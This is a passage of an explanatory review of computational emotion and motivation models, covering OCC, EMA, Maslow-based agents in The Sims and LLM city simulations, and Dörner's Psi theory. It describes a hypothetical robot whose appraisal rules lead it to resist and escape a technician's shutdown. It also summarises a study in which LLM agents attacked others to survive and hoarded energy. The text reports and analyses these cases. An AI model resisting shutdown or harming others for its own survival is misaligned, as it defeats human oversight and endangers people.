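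A further problem arises if the character's face can make only Ekman's six expressions. All 11 of OCC's positive emotions then have to share one smile, and the surprised expression matches none of the model's emotions, because OCC doesn't count surprise as one. Ortony later proposed a reduced set of ten emotions for believable characters. Minsky had asked whether machines could be intelligent without emotions, and Bartneck and colleagues ask in reply whether emotional machines will have intelligence.

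### Coping, rules and moods

*EMA* (EMotion and Adaptation) fills two of OCC's largest gaps by modelling how emotions change over time and how they affect an agent's choices. The agent maintains a representation of past events, its current situation and its plans, and continuously appraises everything in it. It then copes with whatever stands out most. Coping changes the representation, which the agent appraises again.

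Marsella and Gratch demonstrate this with an accident in their laboratory. They were filming two actors, one of whom held an umbrella, when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds the actor with the umbrella looked startled, backed away, raised the umbrella as if to hit the bird, and then relaxed and moved forward to help it.

In the simulation, an unexpected sound causes surprise, so the agent turns to look. It sees the bird, infers that the bird may attack, and finds no promising way to stop it. EMA labels an undesirable, uncertain future event "fear", and because the agent has little control, it retreats. Retreating gives it room to swing the umbrella. The bird is as threatening as before, but the agent now has some control, so its fear turns to anger and it plans to strike. When the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair, the model predicts anger again, whereas the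 real actor seemed concerned for the bird.

To reproduce those 2.6 seconds, the researchers had to write eight statements about the world, seven possible actions and a set of preferences, such as not wanting to be injured. They also added a special rule to make the agent suspect an attack, and chose how many milliseconds each action took. They acknowledge that these timings gave them a lot of freedom to fit the video. The simulation shows that one set of appraisal rules can produce rapid changes of emotion, but it is weak evidence that the actor's mind worked that way.

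EMA's agents can also cope by changing what they believe or want. Suppose the robot thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being late and assigns lateness a disutility of 0.6, so the threat scores 0.30. "Wishful thinking" might lower the believed chance to 20 per cent and the threat to 0.12. "Distancing" would instead make the robot care less about being late, lowering the 0.6. EMA's agents are more likely to use these strategies when they have little control. The strategies suit a model of people, who cope in much the same way, but a hospital wouldn't want a robot to care less about delivering insulin because the lift was out of order.

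When the agent has more control, it tries to change the world. Suppose the delivery robot runs EMA and recognises that the approaching technician will switch it off, making its parcels late, unless it drives away. The technician is responsible for an undesirable event that the robot can control, so EMA's rules produce anger and a plan to escape. These rules take account of blame and control, but not of whether she is entitled to switch the robot off. A designer could add a strong preference for obeying technicians, but would have to choose its strength relative to the value of every parcel.

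FAtiMA, an architecture for social characters, relies on rules written by an author. According to *CHARET* (2021), logical rules define both the emotions and the decisions of its characters. An author might write that a schoolboy finds it very undesirable when a classmate knocks his books to the floor, and that he cries when his distress is high enough. These rules are easy to inspect and correct. But the author has to anticipate each kind of situation, so the boy won't react to a cruel text message if nobody wrote a rule for one.

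ALMA, "A Layered Model of Affect", covers three timescales. According to Smith and Carette's *Design Foundations for Emotional Game Characters*, it uses OCC for brief emotions, a space of pleasure, arousal and dominance for moods, and five personality traits for lasting differences. Personality determines the initial mood, and each emotion then shifts it. A virtual receptionist might scowl at a rude visitor for a few seconds, remain inattentive for the next half hour, and still be agreeable the next week. Personality also affects how strongly she reacts and how quickly her emotions fade. ALMA therefore addresses Bartneck's complaint about personality, but it still calculates emotions from tags that the character's designer attaches to events in advance.

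### What the tests measured

Most evaluations test whether an agent's emotions look right to people or match what people report. Marsella and Gratch compared EMA's output with the answers of people who imagined themselves in slowly developing stressful situations. The results were broadly consistent, but they also led the researchers to revise OCC's conditions, including by adding control to the definition of anger. This is one of the few cases in which testing a program changed the taxonomy behind it.

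Ojha (2020), in *An Ethically-Guided Domain-Independent Model of Computational Emotions*, also used human ratings. He compared his system's appraisals with those of participants who considered the same scenarios, and trained it on data to link appraisals to eight emotions. Learning the weights of these links is a clear improvement on guessing them, but the system still needs goals, standards and attitudes before it can appraise anything.

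Bartneck and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot whose face had only two moving parts could express a range of emotions and made the interaction more enjoyable. In another, users perceived emotions much the same way whether a robot or a character on a screen expressed them. If a face with two moving parts can make an interaction more enjoyable, users' enjoyment is weak evidence that a robot or character uses 22 emotion types or any particular theory of appraisal.

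The best-known test of learning involved *FearNot!*, an anti-bullying program whose characters ran on FAtiMA. A child watches a virtual pupil being bullied, then advises the victim on what to do. In 2010 Maria Sapouna and colleagues reported a trial with 1,129 children in 27 British and German primary schools. Among children who were being bullied at the start, those who used the program were about 40 per cent more likely to have escaped it a week afterwards than those still waiting to use the program. When the researchers analysed the countries separately, they found a significant effect only in Britain. The comparison group had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the emotion model from that of the stories or the advice.

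Researchers have rarely tested whether emotions improve an agent's own decisions. An experiment could give two agents the same goals, knowledge and planner, remove the emotions from one, and compare how they cope with unfamiliar problems. In EMA's case the difference might be small. Marsella and Gratch write that labels such as "fear" are primarily a convenience, useful for choosing a facial expression, and that the underlying appraisals determine how the agent copes. The labels affect coping only through the agent's mood, which can determine whether hope or fear prevails when the two are equally strong.

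In *The Sciences of the Artificial Emotions*, Gratch argues that modellers have taken psychological theories too literally. Any agent with goals needs to estimate how likely events are, how much they would benefit it and how far it can control them, so much of what psychologists call appraisal may just be ordinary reasoning. He borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant whose path across a beach is complicated because the beach is. An agent's changing emotions may likewise reflect a complicated situation rather than complicated emotional machinery. This is a reason to keep OCC's variables but be sceptical of its 22 emotion types.

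### Emotions from rewards and from language models

Reinforcement learning offers a way to calculate emotions without annotating every event. The agent learns from rewards how much future reward to expect in each situation. If V is that expectation, r the reward it has just received and γ the weight it gives to the future, its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation).

Some researchers interpret a positive error as joy and a negative one as distress. With γ at 1 and no immediate reward, a robot that expected 7 points and enters a street worth 9 has an error of +2, or 2 points of "joy". If roadworks make the street worth only 4, the error is −3, or 3 points of "distress". Good and bad expectations can similarly represent hope and fear.

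The 2018 survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, by Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker, describes agents that used emotion to modify their rewards, their choice of actions or the settings of the learning process. In other agents, emotion was calculated from learning but had no effect on it, although it could still show a human observer how the learning was going. Many of the experiments took place in small simulated worlds. The method removes much of the hand-written appraisal, but a designer still chooses the reward. The cognitive architecture SOAR converts appraisals into a reward signal. Smith and Carette warn that, unless designers take care, the agent can get caught in a loop in which its appraisals feed its own reward.

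Appraisals can also come from language. Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella (2026), in *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion*, built a humanoid robot that talks to itself about things it notices, such as noise, untidiness, its battery level and the temperature of its joints. Each remark can prompt it to look around again or recall something, until there is nothing left to evaluate. It then calculates likelihood, desirability, control and changeability, and uses them to select one of five emotions. People nearby can hear how it reached that emotion, which a smile alone would not show them.

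The robot matched human patterns more closely than EMA did in many of the tests, which used the same stress questionnaire as the earlier evaluation of EMA. But Pipitone and colleagues had designed the robot's formulas to reproduce the trends in that questionnaire, so some of the agreement resulted from the design. They also asked people to watch the robot in a series of scenes and judge its emotions. This test is more independent, but it again measures how the robot appears rather than how well it decides.

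A language model can perform the appraisal. Maximilian Croissant and colleagues (2024), in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*, had a model first describe how a game character would feel about the conversation so far, then use that description to write the character's reply. This version did better than simpler ones in their tests of user experience. A language model also removes much of the difficulty with world knowledge that Bartneck raised, because it can connect bananas with hunger, generosity or theft without a table of events.

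A language model still needs goals and standards to play a character. Suppose a game designer asks one to play a moneylender whose customer can't pay. The prompt may say that he wants the money but not whether he thinks it acceptable to threaten her family. The model will then probably fill in a standard from its training, and the designer may not notice which one it used until the moneylender, who was supposed to be frightening, feels sorry for the customer and cancels her debt.

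## Maslow's hierarchy in The Sims and in simulated citizens

OCC can work out how a character feels about an event only after somebody has decided what the character wants. A list of human needs can supply those wants, and engineers usually choose the one that the American psychologist Abraham Maslow published in 1943. ICOM used a similar hierarchy to adjust how much each input mattered. Needs have a larger role in the video game The Sims and several simulated cities, where they determine what a character does next. Unlike Plutchik's wheel and OCC, Maslow's theory also includes a rule for which aim takes priority when two conflict.

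### Five needs in order

Maslow sorted human needs into five groups. The lowest group is physiological needs, which include food, water and sleep. The next three are safety, love and belonging, and esteem, which covers both self-respect and the respect of others. The highest is self-actualization, his term for becoming whatever one can be. "What a man can be, he must be," he wrote, and a musician who never plays will be restless even if she is safe, loved and admired.

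In Maslow's theory, a lower need dominates until it is largely met. A hiker who has been lost for two days without water thinks about water rather than her quarrel with her sister. Once she has drunk enough and found shelter, the quarrel starts to bother her again.

The word "largely" matters because Maslow didn't think one need had to be completely satisfied before the next appeared. He illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, who might be 85 per cent satisfied in physiological needs, 70 per cent in safety, 50 per cent in love, 40 per cent in self-esteem and 10 per cent in self-actualization. He also listed exceptions, such as people who care more about esteem than about love, and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. Later writers drew the famous pyramid, which doesn't appear in his 1943 paper, and its separate layers make the theory look stricter than it was.

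A programmer can code Maslow's hierarchy in at least two ways. Under strict priority, the machine deals with the lowest unmet need and ignores the others. Under a weighted score, the machine counts every need and gives more weight to those further from being met. Maslow's text is somewhere in between, but most people remember it as strict priority, which takes only a few lines of code.

### Needs that matter, in no firm order

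Maslow based his hierarchy mainly on clinical experience, and systematic tests came later. In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed ten factor-analytic studies, which examined whether questionnaire answers fall into Maslow's five groups, and three studies in which people ranked the needs by importance. The studies gave the hierarchy only partial support, and none of the ten factor analyses found all five needs as separate factors.

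Wahba and Bridwell also reviewed tests of how the hierarchy is supposed to work. If deprivation makes a need dominant, people should rate a need as more important when it is less satisfied. Surveys taken at a single time showed no clear evidence of this, except for self-actualization. If satisfying one need activates the next, people should care more about higher needs as their lower ones are met. Studies that followed people over time didn't find this. Wahba and Bridwell concluded that the theory was almost untestable. But much of the data came from employees answering questions about their jobs, so it is weak evidence about people who are starving.

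Louis Tay and Ed Diener could include many poorer people in 2011, because they used a worldwide Gallup poll of 60,865 people in 123 countries. They compared people's well-being with whether they had food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In a simplified form, the question is which terms belong in

W = a + bF + cS + dFS,

where W is well-being, F is 1 if a person has enough food and 0 if not, and S does the same for social support. If support were worthless to hungry people, c would be zero and d would be positive. If support helped everyone equally, c would be positive and d would be zero. Tay and Diener's results were much closer to the second pattern. Meeting each need went with greater well-being in every region of the world, largely regardless of whether the other needs were met. A hungry person with good friends tended to be better off than a hungry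 person without them.

There is therefore good evidence that these needs matter almost everywhere, but only weak evidence for their order. Tay and Diener found a fairly consistent order in which people fulfilled their social and psychological needs, but that may partly reflect how hard each need is to fulfil. Their study also measured well-being, while a builder needs to know what people will do in the next ten minutes, which isn't necessarily what makes them feel better over a year.

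Engineers have mostly used the 1943 version of Maslow's hierarchy, though several psychologists have since revised it. In 1969 Clayton Alderfer reduced it to three groups of needs (existence, relatedness and growth), which can all be active at once. He added that someone who fails to satisfy a higher need may go back to pursuing a lower one, as when a lonely person overeats. In 2010 Douglas Kenrick and his colleagues removed self-actualization as a separate level and put finding a mate, keeping one and raising children at the top. They also drew the levels as overlapping, to show that earlier needs can take over again.

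### How a Sim decides what to do

The Sims, which Will Wright designed and the studio Maxis released in 2000, lets players run a household of simulated people. Wright drew on Maslow's paper, among other sources, for the way his characters behave. Each character has eight meters that fall over time: hunger, comfort, hygiene, bladder, energy, fun, social contact and the pleasantness of the room. None of the meters tracks esteem or self-actualization.

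The characters know very little about the world. Each object advertises which meters it can raise and by how much, so a fridge advertises food and a bed advertises energy. The instructions for using an object are stored with it, which let the designers add new objects without changing the characters. This system supplies the triggers, but only because somebody has labelled everything in the house. Game developers supplied OCC engines with appraisals in the same way.

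A character who is free to act scores the advertisements by its current needs, then picks at random from the best few. The real game also discounts distant objects, but a simplified version of the rule is

score = Σ (1 − level/100) × promised gain,

where the sum covers all the meters an object would raise. Suppose a woman's meters stand at 40 for food, 60 for energy, 10 for fun and 20 for company. Her weights are then 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8.

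| Option | Promised gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a visiting friend | 25 fun, 25 company | 42.5 |
| Eat from the fridge | 50 food | 30 |
| Watch television | 30 fun | 27 |
| Sleep | 60 energy | 24 |

If the game picks from the top three, she is equally likely to talk, eat or watch television.

Under strict priority, she would instead meet her needs in the order food, energy, company, fun. If each need counts as met at 50, she eats, because her food is at 40, and she would do so even if her company meter were at zero. If each need counted as met at 30, her food and energy needs would both be met, and she would go to her friend. The threshold can therefore matter as much as the order, and Maslow's "largely met" doesn't specify it.

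Strict priority also needs some way to make her finish what she starts. A few bites raise her food from 49 to 51, so she leaves the table to find her friend. A minute later her food is back at 49 and she returns to the fridge. The delivery robot had the same problem when the dog passed behind a van and it kept advancing and retreating.

The weighted score avoids some of this, but it has no hierarchy, because a meter's weight depends only on how empty it is. A designer can restore some of Maslow's order by making food count double. The fridge would then score 60 and come first, though a good enough party could still score higher.

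Wright has remarked that the characters' autonomy was "too good". Characters who look after themselves well leave the player with little to do, so the complaint makes sense for a game, though it would be an odd one about a scientific simulation. Having the characters choose at random from their best few options helps a little, because it makes them less predictable and slightly worse at looking after themselves.

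Wright has also described a Joy Booth, an object that characters could not leave. Such an object could easily arise under the simplified rule. Suppose a booth offers 25 points on all four of the woman's meters. It scores 67.5, well ahead of her friend. After one visit her meters stand at 65, 85, 35 and 45, and the booth still scores 42.5, against 30 for the friend and 17.5 for the fridge. If she always took the best option, she would stay until her meters were nearly full and go back soon after they began to fall. The arithmetic is correct, since the booth is the best way to fill the meters. But the designer wanted her to have friends and cook dinner, and used the meters as a stand-in for that.

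### Alice and her eleven desires

Language models remove much of the labelling that The Sims needed, as they did for characters built on OCC. *Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent, or D2A, which decides for itself what to do all day. The main character, Alice, lives in a locked house with four well-stocked rooms. She has 11 desires, including hunger, cleanliness, safety, social connection and spiritual satisfaction, each scored from 0 to 10 by how well it is satisfied.

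Each desire also has an expected level, which depends on Alice's personality. For social connection, the level is 9 if she is extremely sociable and 7 if she is slightly sociable. At every step, each score has some chance of dropping by a point. Because language models often handle bare numbers badly, the model turns the scores into words, so that a 2 for food becomes "nearly starved". It then proposes three activities, predicts how Alice would feel after each, and picks the one that seems to satisfy her best. After she acts, the model updates the scores.

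To measure how well this works, Wang and colleagues add up the shortfalls:

dissatisfaction = Σ max(expected level − current level, 0).

Suppose Alice expects 9 for company and has 3, and expects 7 for food and has 5. Her dissatisfaction is the sum of the two gaps, 8. A meal that filled her up would lower it to 6, while a phone call worth 4 points of company would lower it to 4. A missing point of food counts the same as a missing point of spiritual satisfaction, so the sum uses Maslow's needs without his order of priority. In one trial, Alice arrived at a party in Central Park with hunger, thirst and social connection all at 1. She was extremely sociable and only slightly greedy, and she began by joining a group discussion, whereas strict priority would have sent her to a food truck.

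Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents that used the same language model. ReAct reasons before each action, LLMob plans from habits in a character's profile, and BabyAGI works through a ranked list of tasks. GPT-4o read pairs of daily routines and judged which seemed more human. It preferred D2A's in 85 per cent of comparisons with ReAct, 72 per cent with LLMob and 66 per cent with BabyAGI. Each percentage comes from 100 comparisons, but these reused only 15 routines per agent, so it is less precise than 100 independent comparisons would make it. Human judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o. More than three quarters of them preferred the same routine in 11 of 19 test pairs, and GPT-4o chose that routine in all 11.

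D2A also kept dissatisfaction lower than the other three agents did when the desires started at random levels. This result is less impressive because only D2A had information about its desires. When every desire started at 5, as on an ordinary morning, D2A's advantage mostly disappeared, but its results were still the closest to those of three people who planned a morning in the same house.

Changing parts of the system was more informative. Without the verbal descriptions, Alice met her desires more slowly. Adding a planner that scheduled several hours ahead made her slightly worse, perhaps because she stuck to the plan even after her desires had changed. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare D2A with an agent that had the same 11 desires in Maslow's order, which would have tested the hierarchy itself.

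### Citizens with thresholds

Simulated cities apply the same idea to whole populations. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, used language models to simulate more than 10,000 people and 5 million interactions, and studied questions such as how a universal basic income or a hurricane might affect a society. Some of the same researchers explain how such needs can work in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (Yan, Piao and colleagues, 2025). Hunger and tiredness follow a formula:

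need now = min(maximum, need before + natural increase − amount satisfied).

If hunger is at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 over the next hour, a snack worth 0.2 lowers it to 0.3. For safety and belonging, the language model estimates how much each event changes the need. A snub from a colleague might raise an agent's need for company by an amount the model estimates from the agent's character and memories. The higher needs therefore depend on unwritten judgements, much like the moneylender's standards in the previous section.

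Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *CitySim*, built on AgentSociety and gave its people four needs, which are hunger, energy, safety and social connection. A high score means that the need is satisfied, and each score falls at a steady rate:

score now = max(0, score before − decay rate × time passed).

When a score falls to its threshold, the need becomes pressing and may interrupt whatever the person is doing. Suppose a clerk starts work at seven with a hunger score of 0.9 that falls by 0.1 an hour, and the threshold is 0.3. She breaks for lunch at one o'clock. If her social score starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 an hour, with the same threshold, she will want to talk to somebody at eleven.

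When several needs are pressing at once, CitySim always handles hunger first, then safety, tiredness and social needs. Bougie and Watanabe cite Maslow, but he counted sleep among the physiological needs, which he put before safety. In CitySim, a nurse coming off a night shift with an energy score of 0.02 and a safety score just under its threshold would see to her safety first. This departure from Maslow may be sensible, but it is the designers' choice. Esteem and self-actualization have no scores. They affect behavior only indirectly, through long-term goals that the model revises about once a month and leisure that fills gaps in the day.

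*MobileCity* (2025) represents Maslow's hierarchy through the rates at which needs decay. Physiological needs decay faster than higher ones, so residents must attend to them more often, but they don't automatically override other needs. The rates also differ between residents, and those who live alone lose their sense of social connection sooner. The paper groups pleasure with love and belonging, which Maslow might have questioned.

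Berga (2026) interprets the hierarchy even more freely in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*. The software, AGIMUD, runs text-based worlds in which people and AI characters can meet. Berga assigns resting to physiological needs, exploring to safety, socialising to belonging, gathering resources to esteem, and combat to self-actualization. Maslow's own examples of self-actualization were people like musicians and poets. A character doesn't automatically start a fight once its lower needs are met, because AGIMUD uses a separate score to select actions. But a reader who saw "self-actualization: 0.9" in a log would probably not think of combat, which is the kind of misunderstanding McDermott warned about.

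### Plausible days in Paris and Shanghai

Yan and colleagues compared their agents with the recorded movements of 159 people in Beijing over a week. When they removed the motivation module, the error rose from 0.023 to 0.371 for how widely people ranged, and from 0.038 to 0.433 for how many places they visited each day. Modelling needs clearly helped, but the experiment couldn't show whether Maslow's needs were better than any other reasonable list, or whether their order had any effect.

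Bougie and Watanabe ran 1,000 CitySim agents in a simulated Tokyo and found that the time they spent on work, housework, sleep and other activities closely matched a national survey. GPT-4o also rated CitySim's routines as more human than those of its rivals, including AgentSociety. CitySim was less successful at predicting which of five levels of well-being real people would report. It scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of AgentSociety at 0.28 but behind a conventional statistical model at 0.45.

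Santos, Viana and Silva ran a stricter test in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (June 2026). They simulated 504 people in greater Paris for a week and 500 in Shanghai for ten days, then compared the simulated movements with location data from real residents. CitySim's code isn't public, so they rebuilt it from its published description, and some of the errors may come from their reconstruction.

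Santos and colleagues measured many of the differences with the Wasserstein distance, which is easy to calculate for two lists of the same length. Suppose three real trips are 1, 2 and 9 kilometres long, and three simulated trips are 2, 5 and 20. Matched in order of length, they differ by 1, 3 and 11 kilometres, and the error is the average, 5 kilometres. For Shanghai, they also compared the real residents with another 500 real residents, to see how much two samples of real people differ.

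| Error in | Paris, AgentSociety | Paris, CitySim | Shanghai, AgentSociety | Shanghai, CitySim | Shanghai, other real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip distance (km) | 14.83 | 7.53 | 8.73 | 3.97 | 0.48 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.41 | 24.32 | 9.30 | 19.30 | 0.29 |
| Time spent at a place (hours) | 3.96 | 30.24 | 4.79 | 36.39 | 0.26 |

Even the best simulated distances differed from the real data about eight times as much as a second sample of real people did. CitySim did better than AgentSociety on distance but much worse on how long people stayed in one place, though its Paris figure for the latter varied enormously between runs. In AgentSociety's Paris, people tended to visit the right districts, but activity often peaked 3 to 12 hours too early or too late.

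Nevertheless, the days looked reasonable. AgentSociety's Parisians divided their visits among home, work, leisure and other purposes in nearly the right proportions, with a divergence of 0.03 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The order of their activities was less accurate, at 0.11. CitySim's figures were 0.09 for proportions and 0.24 for order. A judge who reads that someone went to work, had lunch and came home will find nothing strange, because the description doesn't mention that the sandwich shop was 40 kilometres away.

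### Hungry people sent to the wrong place

Many of these errors arose after a need had been identified, so they can't be blamed on Maslow's hierarchy. In AgentSociety, the language model is supposed to choose a type of place, such as a restaurant, and a rule then favours nearby ones. With equal numbers of places around, a restaurant 1 kilometre away is 100 times as likely to be chosen as one 10 kilometres away. Santos and colleagues found that when a need prompted a trip, the simulation could skip both steps and pick from every place on the map, so a hungry person might set off for somewhere distant that served no food.

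The map made this worse. Of the 223,149 places listed for greater Paris, 57 per cent were benches, bicycle racks, litter bins, recycling points or post boxes. A hungry simulated Parisian who chose uniformly at random from the whole list would usually end up at one of them, however realistic the hunger was.

Santos and colleagues fixed this fault in their version of CitySim, which probably explains part of its improvement on distance. But CitySim's more elaborate choices also caused problems. Its agents looked for very specific destinations, such as places for bird spotting when a park would have done, and the extra deliberation kept them at home longer. In some Shanghai runs, agents searched repeatedly for kinds of places that didn't exist nearby and wandered erratically. Strict priority could add to this problem, since a need that an agent can't satisfy remains its top priority.

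An experiment by Yan and colleagues also suggests that behaviour depends on choices made after a need arises. They gave two versions of their agents the same level of social need but removed the planning module from one. Real people's social trips had a median length of 5.02 kilometres, compared with 3.44 for the agents with planning and 8.06 for those without it. The agents without planning also made nearly twice as many social trips as those with it. Since both versions had the same need, the difference came from how they decided whether to visit or phone a friend, and which friend to visit.

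The need modules may still be at fault. Agents that are active at the wrong hour may have decay rates that are too slow, or a threshold in the wrong place. Santos and colleagues didn't test the needs separately, and they gave their agents no friends at the start, which probably interfered with the social need. One test would be to give each agent a realistic destination whenever a need became pressing and check whether the timing was still wrong. Another would be to reverse the order of the needs and check whether the results got worse. If they didn't, the hierarchy's ordering would not be improving the simulation.

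### Survival without a need module

Language models may also have something like needs before anyone adds them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents based on eight models from 2024 and 2025 into a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid. Agents use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and they die if they run out. They can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The agents received no instruction to survive and no other goal.

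In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. One attacker sent its victim a message first: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

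Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed survival strategies from human writing. This is plausible, since starving people in stories usually try to survive. But although the instructions didn't specify a goal, they came close to suggesting one. They told the agents that they would die without energy, and they listed killing another agent as a way to get it.

Adding a sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its earlier aggression may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop fits at least as well with a model that infers what kind of story the prompt describes and produces the behaviour expected in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the sentence. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only six trials per condition,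 so GPT-4o's attacks probably fell from five to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive doesn't fit its results well, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in either condition.

Another experiment set survival against a task. The agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, and in one version they had to cross a band of poison to reach it. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it wasn't. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. It is unclear whether the reluctant agents were protecting themselves or the task. The instructions warned that anyone who stepped on the poison would "die soon", and a dead agent can't collect treasure, so even an agent pursuing only the task had a reason to hesitate.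 A better test would guarantee that the agent could deliver the treasure before it died.

Either explanation creates a problem for anyone who adds a need module to a language model. The designer may set hunger to zero and assume the agent no longer wants food, while the model still acts on what it has learned about people who are running out of energy. Copying Maslow's order would add to the problem, because it puts the agent's own survival ahead of everything it might do for others.

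The Sugarscape agents also had an energy supply, but no level of it counted as enough. One agent, in a part of the grid full of food, held 343 units, more than twice the energy that reproducing used. It stayed in place that turn, but the note it wrote for its own memory began "Resource-abundant environment confirmed" and listed "systematic energy accumulation" as its priority.

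## Dörner's Psi theory: needs with set-points and no built-in emotions

In the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, every need has a set-point, a level that counts as enough, which the Sugarscape agents' appetite for energy lacks. Dörner's group at the University of Bamberg has worked on the theory for more than 40 years, according to *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022). He started with a short list of needs and a mechanism for meeting them, but built in no emotions. For Dörner, as for Sloman, words such as "anger" and "anxiety" describe what the whole system is doing. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach later turned the theory into an AI architecture called MicroPsi.

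### A steam engine on an island

In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe a simulated steam-powered vehicle on an island with 45 places. It needs water for its boiler and plant oil for its burner, and at some places falling rocks damage it. It can drive in eight directions and take, sift, suck up, hammer or shake things, but at first it has no information about what these actions achieve.

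Each need works like a water tank with a mark on the side for its set-point. The level falls over time, and a gap below the mark produces a signal that strengthens with the gap's size and duration. Water, energy and avoiding damage are bodily needs. The other three, certainty, competence and affiliation, concern information. Certainty rises when events match the agent's expectations, even if the events are unpleasant, so a walker soaked by a storm he expected gains certainty. Competence rises when the agent meets a need or changes something, and falls while a need goes unmet. Affiliation depends on signs of acceptance, such as a smile, and has no role on the island because the agent lives there alone.

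The agent has to learn what each place on the island offers, whereas the designers of The Sims labelled objects such as fridges in advance. When the agent finds water at a pool beside a hazel bush, it links its memory of that place to the need for water, and the place becomes a goal the next time the agent's water level drops. It also learns to avoid places where it got hurt. Because the agent learns most of its triggers this way, the designer only has to specify which changes in the tanks count as good or bad.

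### From a gap to an action

In a later version of MicroPsi, each need has a value v, from 0 when it is empty to 1 when it is fully satisfied, and a weight ω. The strength of the resulting urge is

α = ω(1 − v)².

With a weight of 1, a robot whose battery need stands at 0.9 has an urge of only 0.01 to recharge. At 0.3 the urge is 0.49. Urgency is separate, because even a weak need may have a deadline:

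β = ω((k − time left)/k)²,

where k is how far ahead a deadline starts to matter. If k is 60 minutes and the battery will last another 12, the urgency is 0.64.

Dörner's agent picks the motive with the highest product of need strength and expected success. Suppose the robot's urge to charge is 0.49 and it has a 40 per cent chance of reaching its dock. Charging then scores 0.49 × 0.4, or about 0.20. Its certainty stands at 0.5, which gives an urge of 0.25, and it has a 90 per cent chance of restoring certainty by exploring an unfamiliar side street. Exploring therefore scores 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23, so the robot would explore while its battery ran down. One remedy is to add urgency to the urge before multiplying. Charging then scores (0.49 + 0.64) × 0.4, or about 0.45, and the robot goes to its dock.

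*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) emphasises that MicroPsi's needs act at the same time, each with its own weight, rather than in Maslow's order. The designer still has to choose the weights that determine the trade-offs between needs.

The agent also has a selection threshold, a margin by which a new motive must beat the current one. With a margin of 0.1, the robot keeps heading for its dock until another motive scores at least 0.55. This keeps it from switching back and forth like the Sim under strict priority, who left the table after a few bites and came back a minute later. If the margin is too large, though, the robot will ignore a sudden danger.

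### Anger and anxiety as settings

The selection threshold is one of several modulators, global settings that affect how the agent perceives, plans and acts. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) explains that needs determine what the agent pursues and modulators determine how. MicroPsi has six modulators. Valence measures how well things are going, arousal measures how pressing the agent's needs are, and dominance measures how much control it has. Resolution level is the amount of detail in its perception and planning, focus sets the selection threshold, and exteroception is how often the agent checks its surroundings.

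A strong need raises the resolution level, but urgency lowers it, so an agent in a hurry makes rough plans. According to Dörner and colleagues, a low resolution level also makes different things look alike. The agent may then mistake a place near its goal for the goal, or try an action that doesn't suit the situation.

Three of the modulators have simple formulas. With every weight at 1, they move towards

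valence = pleasure − pain,

arousal = combined urge + combined urgency − 1,

dominance = √(c × s) + s − 1.

Here c is the current level of the competence need, and s is the agent's estimated chance of handling the event it faces. Urges combine with diminishing effect, so two urges of 0.5 give a total of 0.75 rather than 1.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks two delivery robots on their way to recharge. Both have a battery need at 0.3, 12 minutes of charge left, certainty at 0.5, pain at 0.4 and no pleasure. They differ only in competence, with c and s both at 0.8 for the first robot and both at 0.2 for the second.

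| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Probable behaviour | An observer's word for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.6 | Shoves the tree | Anger |
| Second robot | −0.4 | 0.50 | −0.6 | Backs away and keeps looking around | Anxiety |

Neither robot has a variable for anger or anxiety. The second is more aroused because its lack of competence is itself an unmet need. In a similar example from Dörner and colleagues, an agent on its way to water meets an obstacle. With moderate competence it attacks the obstacle, with low competence it flees or approaches hesitantly, and with very high competence it calmly investigates. However, high competence doesn't guarantee calm under these formulas. Even with c and s at 1, the first robot's arousal would fall only to 0.26, because its battery would still be running out.

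Modulators can distinguish anger from anxiety, but they aren't enough to distinguish all emotions. In the same version of MicroPsi, Bach and his colleagues needed 21 dimensions, including status, sympathy and self-esteem, to characterise 32 emotions. They define envy, for example, as a response to a difference in status that merit doesn't explain. An agent needs beliefs about who deserves what to envy anyone in this sense, so MicroPsi needs much the same appraisals as OCC for social emotions. Dörner's island agent is incapable of grief, pride or jealousy, which he and his colleagues attribute to its inability to reflect on itself.

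### Running the agents

In one run on a simplified island, the agent nearly died of thirst in the first 100 time steps. It hurt itself often and wandered with little sense of direction. Later it planned routes by joining remembered pieces of earlier trips, and eventually it just moved back and forth between one fuel source and one water source.

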